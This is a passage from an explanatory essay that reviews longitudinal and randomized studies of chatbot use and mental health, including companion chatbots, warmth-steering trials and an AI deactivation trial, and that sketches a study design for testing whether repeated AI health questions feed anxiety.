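A study of companion chatbots provides weaker evidence of harm than it first appears to. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their later well-being (−0.03). The link was indirect, through how intensively they used chatbots a year later, but the researchers measured that later use and the lower well-being in the same survey.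 Which of the two came first is therefore as uncertain as in the Florida study.

On the whole, these studies give more support to distress coming before AI use than to the reverse. But they measured people months apart, and a cycle of reassurance and doubt would play out over hours or days. If someone spent a miserable week in March asking an AI about lymph nodes and had recovered by June, that week would not show up in the results.

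### Experiments that assign people to use chatbots

Random assignment rules out confounding and reverse causation only for what the researchers assigned. If participants chose something for themselves, its link to an outcome is still a correlation, even in a randomized trial.

In a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day but could chat for longer.

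In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, such as greater loneliness. This does not prove that heavy use is harmful, because the trial did not randomly assign people to use the chatbot heavily. Lonely people may have had more time or reason to keep talking. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and its main outcomes concerned loneliness and dependence, not anxiety or depression.

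Assigning people to use AI also has a weakness, because someone told to discuss her feelings for five minutes may react differently from someone who opens ChatGPT because she is frightened. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), an analysis of a 28-day trial with the same combinations of topic and format, argues that it matters whether people choose how they use AI.

A larger trial did measure anxiety and depression. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional and personal topics and others about British politics. The researchers also varied the chatbot's warmth by directly altering the model's internal calculations, which gave them finer control than written instructions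 would.

Warmth made no difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, but the topic had a small effect. People who talked about emotional matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who talked about politics, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.11. That difference is roughly a quarter of the Florida gap in anxiety, which corresponds to about 0.23 standard deviations if symptoms follow a bell curve.

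Even this small effect may not mean that emotional conversations did harm. The researchers ran a parallel study of people who had only one conversation. The group assigned to emotional topics did about as well as those people, and the group assigned to politics did better. That comparison wasn't randomized, but it suggests that talking about politics helped a little and that talking about feelings had no effect.

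Kirk and colleagues also found a pattern resembling part of the proposed cycle. From week to week, about 23% of participants became sadder when their conversations ended, even as they liked the chatbot less. This was more common with emotional topics. It suggests that a habit can grow while its rewards shrink, as reassurance seeking is thought to do. However, these participants were following a daily schedule and were not asking about symptoms.

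The experiment closest to AI health questions involved only one conversation per person. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults choose health, careers or relationships as a topic. They randomly assigned most participants to spend 20 minutes getting advice on their topic from GPT-4o, and the rest to chat with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who got advice said they had followed it. Well-being in the advice group fell relative to the hobby group immediately after the conversation, but the groups did not differ at the follow-up.

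The dip is unsurprising, since talking about a bad knee is less pleasant than talking about gardening, and a conversation with a doctor might well have the same effect. The later result is modest evidence against the idea that one ordinary health question does lasting harm, but we can learn little from it about repeated asking. The main result also combines health with careers and relationships. Comparing only the participants who chose health would be the most direct test available, and it would still be fair because they chose their topic before the random assignment.

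The trials above varied what people discussed or how the chatbot behaved. Only one trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly varied how long people went without AI. Its participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see others in person more often. It had no significant effect on emotional state or general psychological well-being.

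If everyday AI use were keeping people anxious or depressed, two weeks without it might have brought some relief. The trial can't rule out a small improvement, and participants knew which group they were in. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so probably few were asking about symptoms constantly. The trial also suggests that AI could affect mental health by replacing conversations with other people, a possibility that the debate about health questions tends to ignore. Some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked AI. For example, a student who asks her roommate about a rash gets some company, even though the medical answer is worse.

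Trials of companion chatbots have found little effect on people's social lives. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant change in social health or relationships over 21 days. These trials are even less relevant to health questions.

### The missing study

A direct test would need young adults who already ask AI about their health, including enough with high health anxiety to show whether that group reacts differently. It would combine three things that researchers have so far mostly used separately.

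A better study would measure mood often enough to catch a cycle that lasts hours, which is demanding but feasible. *DTVEM-RE* (2026) uses data from 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression who rated their feelings on a phone four times a day for about a month. The median patient answered 113 times.

Such a study would also need participants' chat logs, with their consent. Someone who remembers asking "a few times" may have asked about the same mole many times in one evening, and the log would record each question and the chatbot's answer. Zhao and colleagues collected conversation histories from their participants, and 326 of the 442 people who completed their final survey agreed to share usage data again.

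Logs and mood ratings alone would not show whether the chatbot's answers make people more anxious. A new pain can make someone both worried and curious, so worry would rise around the time of the question whatever the chatbot did. Researchers would therefore have to randomly assign people to different kinds of answers. One group could get ordinary replies. For the other, the chatbot would answer a health question fully once, including the warning signs and a sensible next step. If the person asked again with no new symptom, it would point out that the answer hadn't changed and encourage them to wait. It would have to treat any new symptom as a new question, because someone who asks repeatedly may have a serious illness such as appendicitis.

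The explanations would then predict different results:

- If distress simply comes first, people would ask more after their mood worsened, but the change in answers would make no difference to their distress.
- If repeated asking feeds worry, ordinary replies would bring brief relief followed by more questions and more worry. The changed replies would reduce both.
- If a lasting third factor explains the link, people who ask more would be more distressed overall, but an individual's mood would not depend on how much they had asked that week.
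- If asking helps, worry would fall after an answer and stay down, and the person would stop asking about that symptom.

More than one of these could be true, perhaps for different people. Comparing two kinds of answer also can't show whether asking AI is better or worse than not asking. Testing that would require a third group whose chatbot declined ordinary health questions, leaving them to use a search engine, call a nurse or wait.

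The number of people needed would depend on the size of the effect the study was meant to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, the whole Florida gap in anxiety, it would need about 300 people in each group. For a difference of 0.06, as in the trial of emotional and political conversations, it would need about 4,400 in each group. Adjusting for people's distress at the start would reduce both numbers. A company that runs a popular chatbot could easily recruit enough volunteers to detect the smaller effect, but a university team could probably recruit only enough to detect the larger one.
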